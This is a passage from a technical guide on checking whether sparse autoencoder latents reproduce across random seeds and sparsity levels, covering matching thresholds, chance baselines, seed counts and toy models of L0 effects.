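The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions, but a language model's activations are not. If most of their variance lay in 100 dimensions and both dictionaries' directions were confined to those dimensions, the chance level would be about 0.4. For a more demanding baseline, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of their two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its directions but destroys its relation to the other dictionary. No pair in the rotated comparison reached 0.7. They also built a separate baseline for each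 sparsity level from the similarities between unrelated latents, and set the threshold at its 95th percentile. For their SAEs with $k = 256$, this raised the share of matches from 1–4.4% to 12.6–15%. The fixed threshold had missed some agreement at this sparsity level, but the share was still far below the 66% or more at smaller $k$.

### Agreement arrives after reconstruction

Comparing agreement with the chance level shows when in training two SAEs begin to agree. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives a more precise chance level from the order statistics of random unit vectors, and its predictions came within 0.03% of simulated values for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. Dividing the agreement score by the chance level expresses agreement as a multiple of chance.

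The main experiment used a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with $d = 128$. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more similar than random ones. Their MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times chance (implying a chance level of 0.30). On layer 21 of Pythia 410M, Liu varied the width from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of dimensions they use). With enough training, every width reached between 4.3 and 4.7 times chance, including widths at which dictionaries from different seeds had seemed unable to match.

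A flat loss curve is therefore a poor reason to stop training if the aim is a reproducible dictionary, and a low agreement score may only mean that training was too short. The amount of extra training needed depends on the setting. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same delay for runs with limited computing power that reuse a stored set of activations. Most large SAEs are trained in a single pass over a billion or more tokens, so the 1,000-epoch figure doesn't apply to them.

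High agreement early in training can also be misleading. When Liu reinitialised dead latents during training, the MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of runs without this step. A plausible cause is that such procedures often reset dead latents towards badly reconstructed inputs, and SAEs trained on the same data share many of these inputs. Anyone who measured agreement only at epoch 10 would have thought it was excellent, so it helps to measure at several checkpoints.

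### Do matched latents activate on the same tokens?

Two latents can have the same decoder direction but activate on different text. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* constructed an extreme case by shuffling a trained SAE's encoder directions among its latents while leaving the decoder unchanged. Each latent in the shuffled SAE then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with a latent in the original. The study ablated both latents in 640 such pairs, and the two ablations never had similar effects on the model.

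The simplest check is to run both SAEs on the same held-out text, record each latent's activation on every token, and compute the correlation between a latent in one SAE and its candidate match in the other. Lim and colleagues did this for stable latents in Pythia 70M and found a median correlation of 0.90 with the best match. They also paired each latent with its second-best match in the other SAE, its nearest neighbour within the same SAE, and a random latent that activates about as often, and each median was 0.03 or lower.

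This is good evidence that matches at 0.7 or above are usually real in these SAEs. Agreement was highest in the most crowded tenth of latents, at 0.95, against 0.87 in the most isolated tenth, which is evidence against the concern that latents in crowded regions of the dictionary clear the threshold just by landing near any of several similar directions. All the SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably makes matching easier, as Lim and colleagues point out.

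Correlation can also fail to distinguish different features. If two properties always occur together in the test text, their latents will correlate perfectly even if they write different directions, so it is best to compare both the weights and the activations.

### Do they have the same effect?

A researcher who wants to ablate or steer with the match in place of the original needs the two to change the model in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* has a useful formula for this. Take the difference between the two latents' contributions on each token, square it, sum over tokens, and divide by the same sum for the first latent alone. The result is

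$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the size of the second list divided by that of the first. A perfect substitute has $E = 0$. A latent that does nothing has $E = 1$. The paper accepts a pair when $E$ is at most 0.25, the error of a substitute with the right direction and timing but half the strength.

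For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when the strength is $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. Getting the error down to 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. By that standard, two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 are not interchangeable, even if their activations are identical. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the decoder cosine has to be at least 0.96.

That figure agrees with the paper's experimental result. The experiment compared how the network's output changed when a latent was ablated with how it changed when the latent's match was ablated instead, using the same limit of 0.25. The thresholds that best predicted success were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine. The networks were image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the exact values may not hold for language models, but the arithmetic behind them still applies.

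| Image encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs tested | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 2,560 | 512 | 304 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 2,560 | 1,338 | 1,057 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,560 | 2,016 | 1,790 |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but up to 41% of the pairs above 0.7 failed. In these networks, the usual threshold worked as a first filter but was not enough to show that paired latents had equal effects. The passes are unlikely to be due to chance, because none of 4,608 pairs passed when the study shuffled the matches among trained latents.

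Computing $E$ at the SAE's own layer takes much less compute than running the later layers for every ablation. It predicted the outcome wrongly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the two cosines. One of the pairs it got wrong had an $E$ of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new images. It makes sense to screen all pairs at the layer and then measure $E$ at the output for the few latents on which a paper's causal claim depends.

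### Comparing groups of latents

Pairing latents one by one can miss agreement between groups, because two sets of different directions can span the same subspace. To test for this, Gerasimov and colleagues put the decoder directions of a group of latents from seed $a$ into a matrix and use its singular value decomposition to find the $m$ orthogonal directions, collected in $U_a$, that capture most of the group. They then measure how well these directions capture the corresponding group $X_s$ from seed $s$. One way to write the score is

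$$\frac{\|U_a^{\top} X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2},$$

the share of the second group's squared length that lies in the first group's subspace. They compare it with the score that the second group's own best $m$ directions achieve. The two were close even for latents that had no individual match.

Subspaces score much higher by chance than single latents do. A random subspace with $m$ of the $d$ dimensions captures a share of $m/d$ on average, so in GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, 384 random directions capture half. A score of 0.6 for a subspace of that size would therefore be weak evidence of a match. The comparison needs a baseline with the same $m$, preferably built from randomly chosen latents of the same SAEs and not just from random directions.

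A shared subspace also doesn't make the latents interchangeable as a group, because their activations have to combine correctly too. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. In each of the three settings, between 544 and 2,048 pairs had at least one cosine of 0.7 or lower, and the weighted sum reproduced the ablation for at most 11 of them.

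### The control with random transformers

None of these comparisons shows by itself that the shared latents come from what the language model learned. Two SAEs might agree because of the text or the transformer architecture. A direct control is to train SAEs on a transformer whose weights are still random. That transformer has learned nothing, so if its SAEs get the same score as a trained model's SAEs, the score isn't evidence of learned features.

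Auto-interpretation scores do badly on this control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of them randomised in several ways. In many settings, SAEs trained on the random versions had auto-interpretation scores and reconstruction quality similar to those of SAEs trained on the original models. This can happen because a random transformer still gives different tokens different vectors, so an SAE can learn a latent for a particular word, which is very easy to describe.

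Agreement between seeds distinguishes trained models from random ones much better than auto-interpretation scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy. They call the copy a "dead salmon" baseline, after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, a large group of the trained model's latents was stable across seeds, while most of the random model's latents were unstable. The SAEs on the random model could still get high auto-interpretation scores.

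The text was the same in both cases, so word frequencies alone can't explain the stable latents in the trained model. However, the experiment covers only one small model. It also concerns the dictionary as a whole, so it doesn't show that each stable latent corresponds to something the model uses, or that each unstable one is an artefact.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests baseline SAEs on a trained language model, with either the latents' directions or their activation patterns fixed at random values and the rest trained. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. A comparison across seeds would reveal that an SAE's decoder directions were fixed at random, since its best matches would have a cosine of about 0.16, the chance level. This works only if the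 seeds differ, because two SAEs that start from the same seed would have identical fixed directions, and every matched pair would have a cosine of 1 even though neither SAE had learned those directions.

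## Repeat the training with other random seeds

Once the team has a matching rule, it can estimate latent 4,112's reappearance probability. It trains the SAE again several times, changing only the random initial weights, and uses the share of new SAEs that contain a match as the estimate.

### The procedure

The steps below mostly follow Gerasimov and colleagues.

1. Keep the language model, layer, text, width, $k$, learning rate and number of training tokens as they were in the original run.
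2. Keep the order of the data too. Training scripts usually shuffle activations in a buffer, so the shuffling needs a seed of its own. Gerasimov and colleagues keep 262,144 activation vectors in the buffer, draw 8,192 at random for each training step, and use the same seed for these draws in every run.
3. Give each new run a different seed for the initial weights, and compare the dictionaries before training starts. Their best matches should be at the chance level. If they have a cosine of 1, the runs share a seed by mistake.
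4. Train $N$ new SAEs. The original SAE, in which the team found the latent, is the anchor.
5. For each latent in the anchor, count the new SAEs that contain a match and divide by $N$.

In symbols, the estimate for latent $i$ is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j C^{(s)}_{ij} \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $C^{(s)}$ is the table of cosine similarities between the anchor and new SAE number $s$. The term in the sum is 1 if there is a match and 0 otherwise. If the runs are independent, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with $N$ trials and probability $p_i$.

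Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 new SAEs, a stable latent has at least 91 matches and an unstable one has at most four.

Repeating the original run once with its own seed is also useful, because GPU calculations can vary slightly from run to run and any disagreement between these two SAEs can't come from initialisation. The extra runs take less compute than they seem to. They all need the same vectors in the same order, so one pass of the language model over the text can supply every SAE at once.

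When every run uses the same data order, the estimate is probably too high for an SAE that another group trains on its own text. If latent 4,112 passes the first test, the team can also give each run a different data order and count the matches again.

### How much do two runs share?

Paulo and Belrose ran this kind of test on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. They trained each SAE, which had 32,768 latents, on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training data. Under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree, the first two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. The greater width probably accounts for part of the difference, because wider SAEs on Pythia also shared a smaller percentage of their latents.

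They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each comparison, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have no match in all eight. The actual share is far higher, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. If 42% is typical of the other pairs, latents with at least one match have one in about 65% of the other SAEs on average.

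Training with more seeds may never produce a match for every latent. Paulo and Belrose plotted the share of latents found in only one SAE against the number of SAEs. The share fell slowly, and a power law with a constant added fitted it significantly better than one without. Taken literally, the constant means that some latents would never have a match, however many SAEs were trained. But the curve has only eight points, all from the same nine SAEs, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with fifty.

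The 42%, 30% and 35% are the same in the January 2025 preprint and the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Only the preprint includes the claim that close to 60% of learned features might depend on the seed. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, has different figures for what appears to be the same setup. In the post, the first two SAEs shared 53% of their latents, and adding a third reduced the unmatched share from 47% to 35%. Neither the post nor the paper explains the difference. The peer-reviewed figures are the ones to cite, with a note that their 35% comes from nine SAEs, while the post's 35% comes from three.

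Some latents with no match are fairly easy to interpret. In two of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the average auto-interpretation score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8. Latents that appeared in more SAEs had higher scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. If latent 4,112 has a good score, it is therefore somewhat more likely to reappear, but the team still has to check whether it does.

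How often a latent activates doesn't reliably predict whether it has matches in other SAEs either. In the anchor SAE, the most active latents had matches in all eight other SAEs and the rarest had none. In between, the relationship was inconsistent, and many unmatched latents were active more often than latents with matches in all eight.

### Why did earlier studies find more agreement?

SAEs looked much more stable in earlier work on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose cite two studies in which SAEs with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents, one by Leask and colleagues (94%) and the other *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun and others). They note that these earlier SAEs had fewer latents than their own and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK.

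Width is a doubtful explanation for the second study's result. Its GPT-2 SAEs started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia SAEs, although only about 26,000 were alive in the standard SAE that it analyses in detail. The activation function is a better supported explanation. Paulo and Belrose trained several designs on GPT-2 and found more overlap between seeds with ReLU than with TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same at layer 7 of GPT-2, where 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 64. The ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892). On other models, Song and colleagues found TopK more reproducible than ReLU.

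The end-to-end study also reports that the latents of end-to-end SAEs are not robust across random seeds. An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the language model's predictions rather than to reconstruct the activations. Training inserts the SAE's output into the model and penalises the KL divergence between the original and resulting output probabilities, with an added L1 penalty for sparsity. Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from the data samples, which changed with the seed.

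The study's main result is a curve showing how much the language model's prediction loss rises at each value of L0 when the SAE is in place. At layer 6 of GPT-2, an end-to-end SAE with 27.5 active latents per token raised the loss by 0.144, and a standard SAE needed 69.4 active latents to do about as well. This result describes the SAE as a whole rather than any particular latent, so it can hold under a new seed even if every latent changes. To check it, researchers would redraw the curve for each seed instead of matching latents.

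### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

Nine SAEs are too few to say much about an individual latent. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. They compared one SAE, the anchor, with the other 95, and repeated this for a total of five anchors to see how much the choice of anchor affected the results.

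The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder directions and studied a different model, a different part of the network and a narrower SAE.

The mean of 0.75 also describes a typical latent poorly. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% must average about 0.6 to produce that mean, but many of them lie just below the cutoff of 0.95. The paper describes relatively few latents as in the middle.

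A second table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what looks like the same configuration, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Differences of a few percentage points between settings in this study may therefore mean little.

Unstable latents tended to activate rarely, on about one token in 560 on average, compared with one in 230 for stable latents. They also tended to respond to spelling. Typical descriptions were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and words that start with "Div". Stable latents more often had descriptions such as reflexive pronouns or expressions of purpose like "so as to". Among descriptions that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

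The contrast is sharpest at the bottom of the range. By a reappearance probability of 0.05 to 0.10, only 21% of the latents' descriptions contained "substring", and 21% contained "phrase".

Gerasimov and colleagues also gave the descriptions to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to sort them into the two groups without saying what the groups were. After seeing 100 labelled examples, it sorted another 100 with 88% accuracy. That isn't accurate enough to replace retraining. The test set was half stable and half unstable, whereas the anchor SAE had 6,547 stable latents and 1,020 unstable ones with descriptions scoring above 0.7. If GPT-5 were right 88% of the time in both groups, it would correctly flag about 900 latents as unstable and wrongly flag about 790 stable ones. The word "substring" is an even worse guide, because it describes more stable latents (about 740) than unstable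 ones (about 400).

Latent 4,112 may not be stable across seeds, even though its description as a detector of legal citations makes it sound stable. Paulo and Belrose's latent for country names in Supreme Court citations also sounded stable, but it had no good match in the SAE trained with the other seed.

### Removing stable and unstable latents

To test whether unstable latents matter to the SAE's output, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero. They then computed the explained variance of the resulting reconstruction, and put that reconstruction into GPT-2 to measure how much worse the model predicted the next token.

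For a fair comparison, they removed $4N$ unstable latents for every $N$ stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Going by the average frequencies, this more than makes up for the difference, as the unstable group has about 1.6 times as many activations in total. They chose the latents at random and repeated each comparison ten times. In a second version, they rescaled the weakened reconstruction to its original length, in case the damage came only from the vector being shorter.

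Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and made prediction only modestly worse. Removing a quarter as many stable latents worsened both much more. The team can therefore worry less about the unstable latents if it wants to know how well its SAE reconstructs activations overall.

The test is less informative about a single latent because it averages over all tokens, and legal citations make up a tiny share of web text. A latent could be essential for predicting the next token in a citation and still have almost no effect on the average. To test a claim about latent 4,112, the team needs to remove that latent and measure how well the model predicts tokens in citations.

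### More training data

Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased agreement, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion in the GPT-2 setup and trained the same number of SAEs at each token count. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept growing more and more slowly. Later training therefore seems to have moved latents from the middle of the range into the stable group and left the unstable group about the same size.

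When an SAE is trained on little data, standard benchmarks can fail to show how much its dictionary is still changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used four architectures and three language models, ran the SAEBench tests on every SAE, and counted matches using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The two "below the reference" columns are averages over several SAE settings.

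| Training tokens | Loss recovered, below the reference by | Auto-interpretation score, below the reference by | Encoder and decoder pick the same partner | Strict matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 | 0.032 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.002 | 0.008 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.002 | 0.003 | 83.5% | 28.9% |

An SAE trained on 1% of the data came within 0.007 of the reference on loss recovered, but only 2.2% of its latents had a strict match in the reference. Results were similar for the other two language models. For BatchTopK SAEs, strict matches rose from 1.1% to 18.2% on Qwen3 8B and from 1.7% to 14.9% on Pythia 160M as the budget grew from 5 to 50 million.

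The benchmark scores were close but not always equal. For BatchTopK on Gemma, most of the differences from the reference were not statistically significant, but each test had at most four pairs (two widths and two values of $k$), so it could easily miss a real difference. In the ReLU experiments, which had twelve settings, the 5-million-token SAEs were significantly worse on loss recovered, sparse probing and auto-interpretation scores, though by no more than 0.02.

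Three features of the study limit what the match percentages mean:

- It compares each small-budget SAE with the reference, but doesn't report how well two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds agree. If two such SAEs shared only 40% of their latents, then 28.9% would already be close to the ceiling.
- The SAEs may share their initial weights. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, the latents have the same number in both SAEs (2,782 and 1,507). That would be an extraordinary coincidence if the runs had started from different weights. A common start makes agreement easier, so SAEs with different seeds might match even less.
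- The number of training steps is unclear. Ghosh and colleagues state that they kept it fixed, but also that they used each activation once. In batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million last for 244,000. If the small runs were also shorter, part of the rise in matches comes from longer training and not from more varied data.

A seed test still needs new SAEs trained on as many tokens as the original. With shorter training runs, the comparison would find few matches even for latents that reappear reliably after full training.

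Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that only one dictionary gives the lowest expected loss, ignoring the order of its latents, and that training finds it. The plateau in the GPT-2 experiment is a reason to doubt that both assumptions hold for real SAEs.

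### How many seeds are enough?

Many studies, including one by Lim and colleagues, train three SAEs and count the latents that appear in all of them. This rule becomes stricter as the number of runs grows. A latent with a reappearance probability of $p$ matches in all $N$ new SAEs with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.75$, this is 56% with two new SAEs and 10% with eight, so the same latent would probably count as reproducible in a small study and fail in a larger, better one. Reporting the number of matches out of $N$ is therefore better than reporting only whether a latent was found in all seeds.

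The table shows how much a perfect result proves. The last two columns give one-sided 95% confidence limits.

| New SAEs | Chance that a latent with $p = 0.75$ matches in all | If all match, $p$ is at least | If none match, $p$ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 24% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 59 | less than 0.001% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

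A latent with two matches out of two could thus still reappear in fewer than a quarter of runs. The row for eight new SAEs also helps to interpret Paulo and Belrose's 35%. A latent with no match in eight attempts could still reappear in up to 31% of runs, so a latent found in only one of nine SAEs isn't necessarily unique to that SAE.

The limits come from asking how surprising the result would be. If the true probability were 0.95, the chance of $N$ matches in a row would be $0.95^N$. For 95% confidence that the probability is at least 0.95, this chance has to be no more than 5%:

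$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4,$$

which means 59 matches in a row. One miss raises the requirement to 93 new SAEs, and two misses raise it to 124. Even the 95 comparisons in the GPT-2 experiment establish a probability of 0.95 only for latents with at most one miss. A latent that just qualifies as stable there, with 91 matches, has a lower limit of about 0.91. Gerasimov and colleagues use "stable" for an estimate, which is reasonable, but it isn't a guarantee for each latent.

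Few teams can train 59 extra SAEs, and most claims don't need that many. To claim that most new SAEs contain a match for latent 4,112, the team has to show that $p$ is above 0.5. Five matches out of five, or seven out of eight, are enough at 95% confidence.

A good latent can easily fail such a small test. If its true probability of having a match in a new SAE is 0.75, it will have a match in all five of five new SAEs only 24% of the time, and in at least seven of eight 37% of the time. With 23 new SAEs, the team could require 16 matches, and the same latent would pass 80% of the time. Four matches out of five should therefore count as inconclusive, not as evidence that the latent is unstable.

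These calculations apply to one latent that the team chose before counting any matches. If the team tests all 16,384 latents and reports the ones that pass, some of them will have passed by luck. The team should also fix the number of runs in advance, because adding seeds until the result looks good makes a false success more likely.

Measuring a property of a whole dictionary, such as the share of matched latents, usually takes fewer runs because the measurement averages over thousands of latents. The uncertainty still has to be estimated from the spread between runs, because all the latents in one comparison depend on the same new SAE and so are not independent observations. Likewise, the 36 pairs that Paulo and Belrose formed from their nine SAEs come from only nine independent runs.

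Matching latents between wide SAEs can take a lot of time and memory. EleutherAI reports that a standard implementation of the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory for SAEs with 131,000 latents. At that speed, comparing all 36 pairs of nine such SAEs would take 12 days. Matching encoders and decoders separately would double that. For latent 4,112 alone, nearest-neighbour matching is enough and takes well under a second per SAE.

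## Repeat the training at other sparsity levels

Latent 4,112 comes from an SAE with $k = 32$. A larger $k$, and therefore a larger L0, would improve the reconstruction but make the codes less sparse. L0 also affects what the latents mean, because the best direction for one latent depends on how many others can be active at the same time. Researchers often leave out this effect and treat L0 as a free choice between sparse codes and accurate ones.

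Two features are enough to show this. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors. An activation vector contains both with probability 0.1, and $f_2$ alone with probability 0.3. The SAE has two latents and no biases, and only one latent can be active per token. The first latent points along $f_1$, so tokens that contain only $f_1$ add no error.

If the second latent points exactly along $f_2$, the SAE reconstructs $f_2$ perfectly when it appears alone. When both features are present, the SAE can reconstruct only one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1. The expected error is therefore $0.1 \times 1 = 0.100$.

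Now tilt the second latent by an angle $\theta$ toward $f_1$. The reconstruction is the projection of the vector onto the active latent, so the error is $\sin^2\theta$ for $f_2$ alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ for both features together. The expected error becomes

$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The error is smallest at $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$, or $\theta$ of about 17 degrees, where it is 0.070. The tilted latent does slightly worse on the common tokens with $f_2$ alone (an error of 0.08 instead of 0) and much better on the rarer tokens with both (0.45 instead of 1). Training that minimises the error therefore ends at the mixed latent. With two active latents per token, the clean pair would reconstruct everything exactly, so tilting would not reduce the error.

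If $f_2$ occurs alone with probability $p$ and together with $f_1$ with probability $q$, the best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. The latent tilts whenever the features occur together, but never by more than 45 degrees. Its cosine similarity with the pure feature is therefore at least 0.707, and at 17 degrees it is 0.96. In this example, the usual threshold of 0.7 would count every mixed latent as a match for the pure one.

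### Toy models with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this effect in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They generated artificial activations from known, orthogonal features, so they knew the true L0, the average number of features present in each vector.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's small model has five features in 20 dimensions. Each is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. With an L0 of 1.8 (BatchTopK allows fractions because $k$ is an average), the latents for the other four features each picked up some of $f_0$ but nothing of one another. They had started this SAE from the correct dictionary, so training had moved it away from the right answer rather than failing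 to find it.

When they changed the correlation to −0.4, the four latents picked up a negative amount of $f_0$ instead. Stronger correlations and lower L0 values both increased the mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The probability of a feature falls steadily from 0.345 for the first to 0.05 for the last. (These probabilities add up to only 9.9, and the paper doesn't explain why.) An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. One with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, along with some mixed ones. In an SAE with an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and those for frequent features were the worst.

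Starting with too low an L0 is also harder to correct than starting with too high an L0. In a further experiment, L0 moved gradually to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. SAEs that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but SAEs that started at 2 still had many wrong latents.

Two theorems support the low-L0 results. The first covers two features and one active latent, as in the example above. The second covers any number of features in a TopK SAE without biases whose encoder and decoder share their directions. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ is active while feature $j$ is present but its latent misses the top $K$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If latent $i$ starts at the correct direction and tilts slightly toward $f_j$, the expected error changes at the rate

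$$-2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A].$$

In the two-feature example, this rate is $-2 \times 0.1 \times 1 = -0.2$, which is the slope of $E(\theta)$ at zero. The rate is negative whenever $A$ can happen, so the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, and no choice of seed would help.

The theorem doesn't explain all the experimental results. Because feature strengths are positive, the formula predicts positive mixing even for features that are negatively correlated or independent. In the experiments, mixing was negative for negatively correlated features and absent for independent ones. The paper states in a remark that the direction reverses for negative correlations, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

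The likely reason is that the trained SAEs have a bias vector, which the theorem leaves out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned one feature cleanly, and the bias learned the other with a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's probability. Once the bias supplies the average amount of a feature, a latent can reduce the error further only if that feature is more or less common than usual when the latent is active. The latent's correction then has the same sign as the correlation.

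### Why reconstruction can favour the wrong dictionary

Papers on new SAE designs usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. In the larger toy model, the correct dictionary has the higher error at every L0 below 11, so this comparison would favor the wrong SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the 50 true features, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the SAE they had trained at that L0. The correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, and the trained, mixed one had 2.73.

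The same reversal can affect comparisons between SAE designs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a more realistic artificial dataset with 16,384 features, including hierarchies and overlapping directions, and a true L0 of 34. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best but reconstructed the data poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one after another, reconstructed the data better by exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions, without learning the features themselves.

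These results come from data in which every feature is a fixed direction, and language models may not represent features that way. Reconstruction also still matters, because we can't learn much about a model from an SAE that loses most of the activation. Karvonen and colleagues call the plot "necessary but not sufficient", which seems right. They point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly without providing any insight, because it could give every possible vector its own latent.

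For latent 4,112, the team therefore can't use explained variance to judge whether $k = 32$ was a good choice. Explained variance nearly always rises with $k$, and at a small $k$ a high value can come from latents that mix features.

### Detecting a low L0 from the decoder

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents each contain some of the same frequent feature, their decoder directions become more similar to one another. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents within one SAE:

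$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

If the latents were otherwise orthogonal and all tilted 17 degrees toward the same extra feature, every pair would have a cosine of $\sin^2 17° \approx 0.085$ instead of zero. A third theorem in the paper shows more generally that mixing raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ above its value for a perfectly orthogonal dictionary. It does not show that the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ on real activations occurs at the correct L0. Absorption can also raise $c_{\text{dec}}$, by adding a general feature to the directions of more specific latents.

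In the larger toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0, and it was still roughly lowest there when the 50 features had to share 40 dimensions. On real activations, the measure is meaningful only for comparing SAEs of the same width at the same layer, because even random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029.

For their tests on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens per SAE and three seeds at each L0. As a separate check, they measured sparse probing performance on more than 100 classification tasks. At layer 7 of Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, while at layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a long range of higher L0. In both models it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best near 200.

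At layer 12 of Gemma, with a billion training tokens, the minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent can adjust its own threshold. The appendix extends the BatchTopK tests to layer 20.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's survey of public SAEs, most of those with a known L0 had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The agreement between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and sparse probing supports this for Gemma 2 2B, since computing $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't involve the probing labels. The conclusion is less convincing for other models, whose true L0 may differ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

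### Absorption and hedging

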